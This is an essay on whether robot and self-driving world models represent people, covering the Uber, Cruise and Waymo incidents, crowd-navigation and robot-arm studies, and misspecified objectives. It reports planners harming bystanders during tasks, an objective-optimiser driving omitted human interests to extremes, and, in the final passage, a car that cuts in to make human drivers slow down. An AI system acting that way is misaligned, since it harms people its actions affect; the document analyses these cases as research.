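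The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and the typical goal of its class. A vehicle's usual goal, for example, was to continue along its lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's previous positions and started again.

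The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because its design did not account for jaywalking. It could still predict from a person's speed that she would cross, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
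| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. It then had her position but not her velocity, like the single-frame encoders described earlier. When it kept a class long enough to build up some history, it assigned her the goal of traveling along the road instead of crossing it.

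Because of this error, the planner decided 1.5 seconds before impact to steer around her on the right, which would have been reasonable if she had been standing still. But she was walking from left to right, into the car's planned path. By 1.2 seconds before impact that plan was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency for the first time. Until then, the car had slowed only slightly, and only for a right turn ahead on its route.

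A separate rule then delayed braking. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, Uber had programmed the car to wait one second in an emergency so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. If the car could no longer avoid the crash after that, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

Braking at once would have helped only a little under Uber's limits. The car was about 22 metres away, and the software could increase its deceleration by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, longer than it had left. Ignoring any delay in the brakes, it would have hit at roughly 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit on how quickly deceleration could increase from 5 to 20, which would have reduced the impact speed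 to about 23 mph.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone, and an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Uber's poor safety procedures and oversight contributed, as did Herzberg's decision to cross there, which the NTSB thought might have been due to drug use. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

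Of the four kinds of omission, the Tempe crash most resembles absence from the state, specifically a prediction gap. The software represented an object where Herzberg was, but did not predict that it would enter the car's path until it was nearly there. The NTSB does not describe a learned world model in the software. The goals and the rule for discarding history were design choices, so the failure is not evidence about training losses.

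Uber already knew that people sometimes crossed away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally met people doing this, and the operators' training covered it. A predictor trained on those drives might have learned that people cross this way, though perhaps not how often or when. After the crash, Uber made crossing the road a possible goal for any pedestrian and kept an object's tracking history when its class changed. In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

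### San Francisco: a pedestrian in the wrong place

On 2 October 2023, a woman entered a San Francisco crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the lane of a driverless car operated by Cruise and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had. The Cruise car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on for about 6 metres, dragging her underneath.

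According to an engineering review by the consulting firm Exponent (Cruise, 2024), Cruise's system used a deep-learning model to predict the paths of the road users it was tracking. The model correctly predicted that a pedestrian would be out of the car's lane before the car arrived, so the planner accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in the lane. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

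The next failure involved two other agents. Almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, her predicted path and the Nissan's were already consistent with a collision. The planner checked whether either path would conflict with the car's own, but not whether the two might hit each other. The car needed to predict what a collision between them would do, as well as where each was going, because that collision put her in its lane.

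Exponent and Koopman weigh the first impact differently. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed the pedestrian if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. It sent the braking command only 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent still concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable, and that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided it. Koopman gives more weight to the earlier warnings, because the car had tracked her as she stopped in a traffic lane and its camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her.

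The dragging is easier to explain. After the Nissan hit the woman, the software tracked her only intermittently, and it braked because it detected "occupied space" ahead, not because it was tracking a person there. At impact, the car's body hid all but her raised leg from the lidar sensors. The collision system used the latest tracking data, which put her beside the car, so it recorded a side impact.

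The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal collision with a person, but it was programmed to pull over to the edge of the road after a side impact. It was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not recognise this because of a map error, so the car moved off to find a better place to stop. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but never classified or tracked them. It finally stopped the car because the resistance of her body had made the wheels turn at different speeds.

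Classification mattered less here than in Tempe. Cruise's collision system treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person, so Exponent ruled out misclassification as a cause of the dragging. An error in the pedestrian's location was enough to cause it. This was an estimation gap, because the cameras had recorded where she was but the software's internal description had not. Koopman compares it to "forgetting" a pedestrian who has just been hit a few feet away. The video models that lose people when the camera turns have a similar problem in generated footage, but Cruise's software lost someone its sensors could still partly see.

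Exponent traced the dragging to the collision system and the map error rather than to the learned predictor. Before releasing the review, Cruise blacked out much of it, including details of how the predictor worked, so outsiders can't check whether the predictor contributed more.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It found that the cars "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" in incidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise had not told it about the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and told the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that a car with the updated software would have stayed still. NHTSA (2025) closed its investigation after Cruise had stopped operating.

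### Waymo, school buses and children

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, because children may be crossing where drivers can't see them. A planner that considers only the people it has detected could treat the road beside the bus as clear.

NHTSA opened an investigation after a news report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus in Atlanta in September 2025. Texas officials then reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to update their software.

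The incidents continued, and *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the NTSB's preliminary findings on one of them. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children in Austin. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

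The car's software had evidently detected something that might be a school bus, and a person made the decisive mistake. Still, as in Tempe, a single wrong label removed the reason for caution. The preliminary findings don't cover whether the software had detected the children or what it predicted they would do, so it is unclear which kind of omission occurred, if any. They also don't cover whether a learned world model was involved.

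Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Austin's school district had counted about two dozen incidents by January. None involved a collision, and Waymo said it was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. The NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026).

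A Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, and NHTSA (2026) opened a separate investigation. The child reported minor injuries. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*, NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough near the school. That question is partly about people the car had not yet seen, because a good model should allow for a child stepping out near a school even when the sensors detect none.

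After the collision, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb, whereas the Cruise car had moved by itself almost immediately. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of either Waymo incident.

### Injuries per mile

Investigations explain individual failures but can't show how common they are. Estimating an injury rate requires the number of injuries and the distance driven, and early robotaxi fleets had not driven far enough for a precise estimate. Cruise described the San Francisco crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. One injury in five million miles gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.005 to 1.1 injuries per million miles, with the upper bound more than 200 times the lower.

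The number of incidents depends on which events are counted. NHTSA's closing summary lists five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, three of them with injuries, and 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. The two counts may cover different periods or kinds of driving. NHTSA also found that the Cruise car had acted to avoid the collision in all five cases.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel up to January 2025. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists than human-driven vehicles on similar roads in the same areas.

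These large differences count against any claim that Waymo's cars generally ignore people. But the comparison group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the study doesn't show how Waymo compares with careful, sober drivers. The data end before the school bus incidents, but including them would not have affected the result, because nobody was injured.

An injury rate also measures the whole system, including its sensors, speed limits, emergency braking and remote staff. It doesn't measure how often the software foresees a crash, which the collision recall test did measure for Vista and GEM.

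## What do robots that work near people predict about them?

Robots in corridors, shops and homes move more slowly than cars but pass much closer to people, often in spaces too narrow for everyone to keep their distance. Roboticists who work on crowds have mostly kept people in their models, but they disagree about whether to predict each person separately or everyone together, including the robot.

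### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described planners that classify every way forward as unsafe once a crowd becomes complex enough. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, although people would have made room for it. A driving planner can have the same problem in dense traffic.

Growing uncertainty is one cause. Suppose the hospital robot estimates the woman's velocity with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres a second and predicts that she will keep that velocity. After five seconds, the standard deviation of her predicted position is 1.5 metres, so a range that contains her 95% of the time is about 6 metres across, three times the width of the 2-metre corridor.

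Many researchers therefore tried to predict each person more precisely. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that this isn't enough, because a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's path exactly. Suppose two people, each half a metre wide, walk side by side down the corridor. The remaining metre is split into three gaps of about 33 centimetres, too narrow for a robot 60 centimetres wide. If either person moved 30 centimetres sideways, the robot would fit.

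The predicted paths are correct as long as the robot keeps out of the way, but they don't match what the two people would do if it moved slowly forward. A robot that freezes never gets evidence of this error, because it gives nobody a reason to make room.

Trautman's alternative is to predict all the paths jointly. Writing f_R for the robot's path and fᵢ for person i's, the joint distribution has the form

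p(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ) ∝ ψ(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ) · p(f_R) · ∏ᵢ p(fᵢ).

The p terms on the right are the separate predictions. The factor ψ is close to 0 if any two paths nearly collide and close to 1 if all the paths stay apart, so it gives more weight to futures in which everyone avoids everyone else. The robot then follows its own path in a probable joint future.

Trautman tested this in a university dining hall at busy times, over 488 runs, with overhead cameras tracking the diners. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best version performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted each person separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one illustrated run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way, so expecting no cooperation doesn't necessarily make a robot safe. The results come from a single hall,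 and the overhead cameras gave the robot a better view of the crowd than onboard sensors would have.

### When people don't make room

The factor ψ builds in the assumption that people avoid collisions, without measuring how often they do. Suppose that 10% of the time the woman would walk close to the wall anyway, and 90% of the time she would walk down the middle. Let ψ be 1 if the paths stay apart and 0.02 if they nearly collide. If the robot drives down the middle, the model predicts that she will be near the wall with probability

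0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 85%.

The probability has risen from 10% to 85% without any data on how she reacts to robots, and she might be reading her phone and not notice this one. The joint model would still favour waiting here, because the robot waiting while she walks down the middle is far more probable than the robot going while she keeps to the wall. But if the robot needed her to make only a small and common adjustment, it would go. It would then be planning as if it could choose her movement as well as its own, like the sequence models that planned for a lucky outcome.

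Dugas (2022), in *Do Androids Dream of Interactive Navigation?*, writes that human behaviour varies so much that assumptions of cooperation sometimes fail, causing navigation to fail too. In one demonstration, a pedestrian deliberately blocked the robot's path. Dugas gave the robot actions besides moving and waiting, including gestures, speech and touch, and a planner that predicted which sequence of actions would get it to its goal. This let the robot reach its goal in more kinds of situations than ordinary motion planning did. Such a planner also has to predict whether someone will move when asked.

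A robot that assumes people will cooperate can still get better results on average. *Finding the Easy Way Through* (Probst, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) added a general assumption of cooperation to a model of collision risk and used it to steer agents towards gaps in a crowd. In simulation, these agents kept more distance from others and had fewer collisions, though their paths were usually slightly longer. A simulation tests the assumption properly only if some of its pedestrians do not cooperate.

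*Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of guide robots for blind people, describes freezing as an ongoing challenge and attributes it to planners that put large safety zones around pedestrians.

Planners that ignore where people are going can collide with them. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) compares a planner that uses only people's current positions with one whose cost function includes their predicted movement. As crowds grew denser, the first planner's success rate fell from 78% to 18%, mostly because of collisions. The second had no collisions in 300 trials, but its timeout rate rose from 7% to 59%, so it succeeded in at most 41% of trials in the densest crowds. The paper attributes these delays to how the cost function treats people and suggests that changing that function would reduce them.

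*CoCoNav* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a planner that reacts only to the present scene. With 12 simulated pedestrians crossing its path, that planner succeeded in one trial out of ten. The paper's own method, which predicts where people will go, succeeded in eight out of ten.

### World models for crowds

Dugas also trained early world models for moving among pedestrians, first on lidar data and then on camera images. Policies that used these models learned to avoid obstacles and reach goals, and both systems worked in a proof of concept on a real robot.

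A more recent paper, *Seeing Beyond the Next Step* (Hong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), measured how much predicting other people contributes. At each step, a simulated walker chooses from 100 short movements taken from recordings of real pedestrians. Two world models help train it. The first predicts the position and velocity of each nearby person and vehicle after the walker makes a given movement. The second predicts a map of the surroundings, with labels such as pavement, road and building.

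Hong and colleagues removed pedestrians from the second model's training target so that it would learn what kind of ground is beneath them. The first model still predicts people, so the system as a whole doesn't leave them out, as it would with a distractor filter.

Each candidate movement receives the score

r = G − C − P_now − P_future + M.

G rewards progress towards the goal, and C penalises abrupt changes of motion. P_now is the risk from other people and vehicles if they keep their current velocity, and P_future is the risk in the positions the first model predicts. M rewards staying on suitable ground. Training makes the policy favour movements that score better than the alternatives. After training, the policy chooses movements without either world model.

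The table shows the percentage of walkers that reached their destination without a collision.

| Scene | Both models | No neighbour model | No ground model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 83.3 | 51.9 | 66.7 | 40.7 |
| Hallway | 87.5 | 58.3 | 70.8 | 58.3 |
| Zara street | 72.2 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 25.9 |
| Zara street, larger groups | 77.8 | 27.8 | 38.9 | 16.7 |
| Students | 66.0 | 47.0 | 63.3 | 44.7 |

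The intersection percentages are consistent with 54 attempts per version, which would mean 45 successes with both models and 28 without the neighbour model. Without that model, the policy still received the current position and velocity of everyone nearby, and its training score still included P_now. The drop from 83.3% to 51.9% therefore measures the benefit of learning from predictions of how neighbours will move, beyond knowing where they are.

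However, Hong and colleagues didn't get the same benefit from adding standard pedestrian predictors to a model-predictive control planner. The simplest predictor, which assumes that everyone keeps a constant velocity, averaged 56.1% success across the five scenes, and three learned predictors averaged between 51.9% and 54.4%. Their own policy averaged 77.4%. Using both world models for every decision raised this to 80.6%, but each decision then took 1.2 seconds instead of 65 milliseconds, long enough for a pedestrian to walk about 1.7 metres.

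All the navigation tests were simulated in the Unity game engine, in scenes built or adapted from filmed locations. Each world model predicts only one short step ahead, so it can't represent someone who gives way after a few seconds. Both models learned from people walking among other people, and people may respond differently to a robot.

The same question arises when a world model generates the pedestrians for a robot to practise with. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Crowd Generation through World-Model Planning*, trained one on paths from real videos. It rolls out several possible next steps for a pedestrian and scores each by

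J = q − λc,

where q measures how realistic the resulting motion is. When the user marks an area to avoid, c is the share of the crowd's predicted positions inside it, and λ sets how much this matters.

Lee and colleagues then ran three existing navigation methods among these pedestrians in simulated buildings. Giving the pedestrians this kind of objective could raise the robots' success rate and reduce collisions. The robots' software was the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from the pedestrians' behaviour. If a developer set λ too high, the pedestrians would react too benignly to test the robots fairly.

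### The arm and the object

Most robot arms work at a table or bench, and the world models built for them mainly have to predict what the arm will do to objects. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such models against real recordings. Each model received the opening images and the exact sequence of actions, then had to generate the rest of the video. The tasks were picking fruit, hanging a towel, pouring water and pulling a drawer.

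One measure scores, from 0 to 100, how well the positions of the arm and the object in the generated video match the real recording throughout. It outlines each of them in the real recording and matches the visual features inside the outline to features in the generated video. In the first 30 seconds of the recordings from AgiBot's G2 robot, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object. An older model, IRASim, scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model placed the arm or hand more accurately than the object, on both types of robot and with human hands.

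This bias towards the robot's own body arises because the actions specify how the arm moves, whereas the object's motion depends on whether the gripper makes contact and keeps hold. The action-guessing networks that represented the bats in Pong but not the ball had a similar bias, though theirs came from the training loss.

Some of the errors also made the robot look more successful than it was. In one recording the gripper missed a piece of fruit, but the generated video showed it picking the fruit up. Duan and colleagues had tried to prevent this by including failed or clumsy attempts, which made up about 20% of the attempts in their own training recordings. About 40% of attempts in the test recordings failed.

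WorldOracle provides no evidence about bystanders. The human hands in its videos do the task in place of a robot, and the models receive the hands' movements as input. As with the fruit, the robot's actions don't specify where a bystander's arm goes, but the arm also moves without being touched. The low object scores therefore don't show how well these models would predict a person reaching across the table.

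### People in the training recordings

A model's ability to predict bystanders depends partly on how often they appear in its training data and what they do there. V-JEPA 2's predictor was trained on robot video from DROID, a large collection of robot-arm demonstrations. If few of those recordings show a bystander near the moving arm, the model could have little basis for predicting how people respond to the arm, even if it learned to recognise people from internet video.

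A dataset's size isn't a measure of how many people appear in it. Half of DROID's recordings last less than about 15 seconds, according to Duan and colleagues, but someone can cross a room in that time. A useful count would cover DROID, the pooled collection Open X-Embodiment, and the data used to train Cosmos and recent home robots. It should separate people in the background from people who reach into the workspace, and exclude hands that demonstrate the task.

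### A person in the workspace

There is little evidence on what happens when someone enters a robot arm's workspace, and it mostly concerns policies rather than world models. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) includes tasks with a simulated person beside the arm and others in which the arm has to avoid a hand, sometimes one holding the object the arm needs. *SafeStage* (2026) does test policies based on world models, and finds that robots frequently complete a task while violating a safety rule. Its rules cover violations such as unsafe contact and entering forbidden areas, which don't necessarily involve people.

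*HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test. In it, a simulated robot arm works near an animated person in 37 tasks of four kinds. Depending on the kind of task, the person signals what the robot should do, completes part of the job, interrupts it by holding or inspecting an object, or does unrelated work nearby. The person's movements come from motion capture, but scripts determine what the person does and when.

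Zhou and colleagues compared two versions of a hand-written planner. Both receive the position of every object, and one also receives the person's pose, the timing of the person's actions and the current subgoal. The comparison also includes four learned policies, which work from camera images. An episode counts as a success only if the robot completes the task without touching the person.

| Controller | Success | Episodes with a collision |
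|---|---|---|
| Planner with information about the person | 99% | 0% |
| Planner without it | 48% | 29.9% |
| π₀ | 19% | 20.7% |
| ACT | 10% | 10.2% |
| Diffusion Policy | 9% | 17.4% |
| SmolVLA | 6% | 21.4% |

Comparing the two planners is close to a direct test of leaving a person out. But the second planner also lacks the subgoal, so some of its collisions may have come from pursuing the wrong goal.

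Ignoring the person did little harm while they kept to their own work, but a lot when they and the robot needed the same object. When the person was doing unrelated work nearby, the planner without information about them still succeeded 97% of the time, so it collided in at most 3% of those episodes. Its collision rate in the other three kinds of task must therefore have been about 40%. When the person interrupted the task, the planner almost never succeeded. Collisions might be rarer outside the simulation, because a real person might pull a hand away in time, which the scripted one doesn't do, and a real arm might have a separate safety stop.

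The learned policies show that a more capable robot isn't always safer. π₀ completed the most tasks but hit the person about twice as often as ACT. In all four policies, collisions accounted for roughly a quarter of failures, and most of the rest came from trouble handling objects or recovering after the person changed something.

Training with people present raised ACT's average success only from 10% to 15% on tasks that involved a person, and barely changed its success on the same tasks without a person.

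Zhou and colleagues also tested ACT on a real arm, in a task that involved emptying a bin, with 30 trials per condition. After training on simulated scenes without people, it succeeded in 40% of trials when working alone, 13% when a person did part of the job and none when a person interrupted. Training on simulated scenes with people raised the success rate to 33% when a person did part of the job, but the robot still failed every trial in which a person interrupted. The setup couldn't precisely measure the distance between the arm and the person, so these trials don't show whether the training made the arm any safer.

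## Does leaving people out of the model mean ignoring their interests?

Most of the tests so far counted collisions, but a robot can also harm people without touching them, by waking them, startling them or blocking their way. Whether a planner avoids such harms depends on whether its model represents them and its objective counts them.

### Two routes past a ward

Suppose the hospital robot can reach a room by two routes, each taking 60 seconds. One follows a service corridor. The other crosses a metal threshold outside a ward, and half the time the rattle wakes a patient. The designers think waking her is as bad as a 200-second delay. The expected penalty should then be 60 seconds for the service corridor and 60 + 0.5 × 200 = 160 seconds for the ward route.

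Now suppose the encoder keeps the robot's position and drops everything about the patient. Let x be the outcome in which the robot has arrived and she is asleep, and x′ the outcome in which it has arrived and she is awake. Both have the same latent state,

e(x) = e(x′) = z,

so every cost function c that the designers could apply to the latent state gives

c(e(x)) = c(z) = c(e(x′)).

The two routes tie at 60 whether c is a written formula, a network trained on complaints or a penalty of a million. If the ward route were one second shorter, the planner would take it every time.

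The argument has a limit, because the latent state does include the robot's position. Designers could forbid the ward route at night, or train a penalty on past trips, in which crossing this threshold often woke someone. Either would help this patient. But the robot would also avoid the ward when the bed was empty, and it would still wake a patient asleep on a trolley in the service corridor, because a penalty can depend only on features that the latent state retains.

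In a real network, two latent states are rarely identical, so some trace of the patient may remain. If the two states are a distance ε apart, and the cost changes by at most K per unit of distance, the costs differ by at most Kε. With ε = 0.01, a difference of 200 seconds requires K to be at least 20,000. With a cost function that steep, a prediction error of 0.001 could also add a false penalty of 20 seconds.

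### When the model includes people and the objective doesn't

Suppose instead that the model correctly predicts when the patient will wake, but the objective counts only time. The routes tie at 60 seconds again, and the robot behaves as before. This time, however, adding the 200-second penalty works.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that a system optimising an objective that covers only some variables will often push the others to extreme values. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a result of this kind for a model in which people want more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs. The robot's objective includes only some of these attributes. If its optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower one slightly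 and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its objective includes.

In the 2-metre hospital corridor, a robot 60 centimetres wide and a woman 50 centimetres wide leave 90 centimetres of free space. If the objective rewards the robot for keeping away from its own wall, and its only term for the woman is a ban on contact, the planner puts nearly all of that space between the robot and its wall. The woman has to squeeze past with her shoulder against the other wall.

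The sleeping patient is a milder case, because her sleep doesn't compete with the robot's goals. If the routes are equally long, the planner is indifferent between them and wakes her only if it happens to pick the one that disturbs her. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that all attributes compete, and in that case indifference leads to systematic harm. They also show that the harm has no limit if, roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. A rule against contact limits how far one attribute can fall.

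One remedy is to make the robot hold constant every attribute that its objective doesn't mention, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. But the robot can't hold the patient's sleep constant unless its model distinguishes sleeping from waking. Another remedy is for people to keep revising the objective as they see the results, which works if the robot changes the world slowly enough for them to react. If the model leaves out the patient, the revised objective also has to target something the model includes, such as speed near the ward.

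### Counting what others can do afterwards

Designers can't list every way in which a robot might inconvenience someone. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead reward an agent for the prospects it leaves to others. When the agent finishes its task in state s′, it receives an extra reward of (leaving out discounting)

α₂ Σ P(V) V(s′).

V(s′) is the total future reward that someone else can expect from state s′. Since the agent may not know who will come next or what they want, it averages over several possible functions V, weighted by their probabilities P(V). The weight α₂ sets how much other people's future reward counts.

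One experiment tested a version for agents that act at the same time, in which the first agent receives a share α₂ of the second agent's reward. The two agents worked in a small grid world with only one key to a factory that both needed. They lost one point per step, and the second agent lost a further 100 for failing to finish the task.

| Weight α₂ | First agent's behaviour | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
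|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses one point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so it will return the key if it gives the second agent's points any weight above 1/90. Even a small concern for others can prevent a large harm if avoiding it takes only a small sacrifice. Raising the weight above 1 only moves eight points from the first agent to the second.

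In another example, the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through. An agent that gives the owner's interests no weight crosses the garden, and one that gives them a weight of 1 goes around it. With a weight of 10, the agent spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way too. No agents collide in any of these cases, and whose interests prevail depends on the weights.

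Many other penalties for side effects protect only the agent's own future abilities. They would not discourage a robot from parking a trolley in front of a handrail, because the robot doesn't use handrails. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) accounts for others by estimating the reward the agent itself would receive in their place. Under this method, a robot that never sleeps would not be penalized for waking a patient, because being woken would not affect the robot.

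In the grid world, the state included the key, and the other agents' rewards were simple and known. If an encoder dropped the key's location, V would be the same whether or not the agent had returned the key, and no weight would change the agent's behaviour. Alamdari and colleagues also leave open how to learn realistic value functions and how to compare different people's rewards when they are measured on different scales.

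### Bodies without minds

How a robot's action affects someone often depends on things a camera can't see. *Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that silently moves a misplaced medicine bottle. The robot touches nobody, and the move may be efficient, but it is unsafe if the user doesn't know why the bottle has moved. A model that tracks every body and object correctly could still miss that danger.

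Their argument for modelling minds has the same form as the argument about the sleeping patient. Suppose two situations are physically identical, but the user saw the robot move the bottle in only one of them. A model that keeps only the physical state has to make the same prediction for both. If the user would behave differently in the two situations, at least one prediction is wrong.

They therefore divide the state s into a physical part and a mental part, which covers things like beliefs, goals, emotions and social norms. Actions also have two parts: a physical movement or utterance, and the meaning it carries, such as reassurance or deception. The model then has the form

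T(s′ | s, a) = T_phys(s′_phys | s, a_phys) · T_ment(s′_ment | s, a_phys, a_ment).

The meaning of an action appears only in the second factor, because an intention to comfort someone has no effect on the surroundings until the agent speaks or acts. The first factor still depends on other people's mental states, because what they want affects what they do next.

Fei and Zhao tested this with language models rather than robots. They wrote or collected 448 short scenes in text, pictures or video, each with six options for what a character might do next. Their system, MENTIS, has a language model write out the physical and mental state, work out what the character can perceive, predict the result of each option and score it. The table gives the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, for eight language models.

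| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.3% |
| Majority vote over six reasoned answers | 77.9% |
| MENTIS | 87.9% |
| MENTIS without the mental state | 75.8% |
| MENTIS without the physical state | 71.4% |
| People | 98.5% |

Removing the mental state lowered the score by 12.1 points, leaving the reduced system slightly worse than the majority vote. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the full system beat direct answers by 26.4 points in scenes between people and 14.0 in scenes about objects. So writing out people's mental states clearly helps. Fei and Zhao call it necessary for predicting human decisions, but a system without it was still right about three times in four. A language model may also infer what a character believes without writing it down.

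The test measured only how well a system predicts people, so it doesn't show how well the system treats them. The test is also far removed from the video and latent models that robots use. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review, finds that physical world models such as V-JEPA 2 and Genie don't model mental states, and that research on mental states is fragmented. A later framework, *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026), simulates how someone's mental state changes over time, but infers that state from language.

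Fei and Zhao measure the value of mental information by how much it improves the planner's best action. Suppose a woman has her back to the robot, and there is a 30% chance that she hasn't heard it. Startling her carries a penalty of 20, and sounding a chime carries a penalty of 4 because it disturbs the ward. A planner that can't tell whether she has heard always chimes, because the expected penalty for staying silent is 0.3 × 20 = 6, which is more than 4. A planner that can tell chimes only when she hasn't heard, so its average penalty is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The information is therefore worth 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 per encounter.

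If the objective doesn't count startling her, the planner is never penalized for passing without a chime, and the information doesn't help it plan. Value-equivalent models such as MuZero can drop such information, so leaving someone's interests out of the objective can lead to leaving them out of the model too.

### Do capable agents learn about people anyway?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody designed it to have one. If the environment includes people, it seems a capable agent would have to model them too, which may offer some reassurance.

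In the theorem, the agent sees the whole state of an environment with finitely many states, and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can observe its choices can then estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

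√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose the hospital robot must pass the ward a hundred times, and can aim either to wake the patient at most k times or to wake her more than k times. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. Raising k until the robot switches goals shows roughly how often it wakes her.

This works because the goals concern the patient. If all the robot's goals concerned only its own position, and the patient never affected how it moved, the best policy would be the same whether passing the ward always woke her or never did. A policy that ignores her could then be optimal and contain no information about how the robot affects her.

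If the noise brought her out into the corridor and she blocked the robot's way, the robot would have to learn that passing the ward causes this. To be competent, an agent has to learn about people who can help or hinder its goals, but not about people who are only affected by what it does. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer and alert them. That robot has to learn how to find an engineer, but not whether the engineer minds being interrupted.

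When goals do concern people, the theorem still allows an agent to miss rare events. With n = 100, δ = 0.1 and a 1% chance that an action injures someone, the error can be as large as 1.5 percentage points, so the agent could act as if the action never injured anyone. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent doesn't need a model if its goals concern only the immediate result of its next action. The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but it doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan.

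*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, and shows that it holds with a smaller set of goals. But the robot that ignores the patient is still a counterexample if none of its goals depends on her. The theorem is more reassuring about a general assistant that receives many requests involving people than about a delivery robot with one job.

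### Knowing about people and using them

A planner can also use an accurate model of people against them. In 2016, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues described an autonomous car that chose its actions partly for their effect on human drivers, and could make a driver slow down by cutting in front. In the earlier example, the planner went ahead because it was too optimistic about others yielding. This car can correctly predict that the other driver will give way, and it gains when they do.

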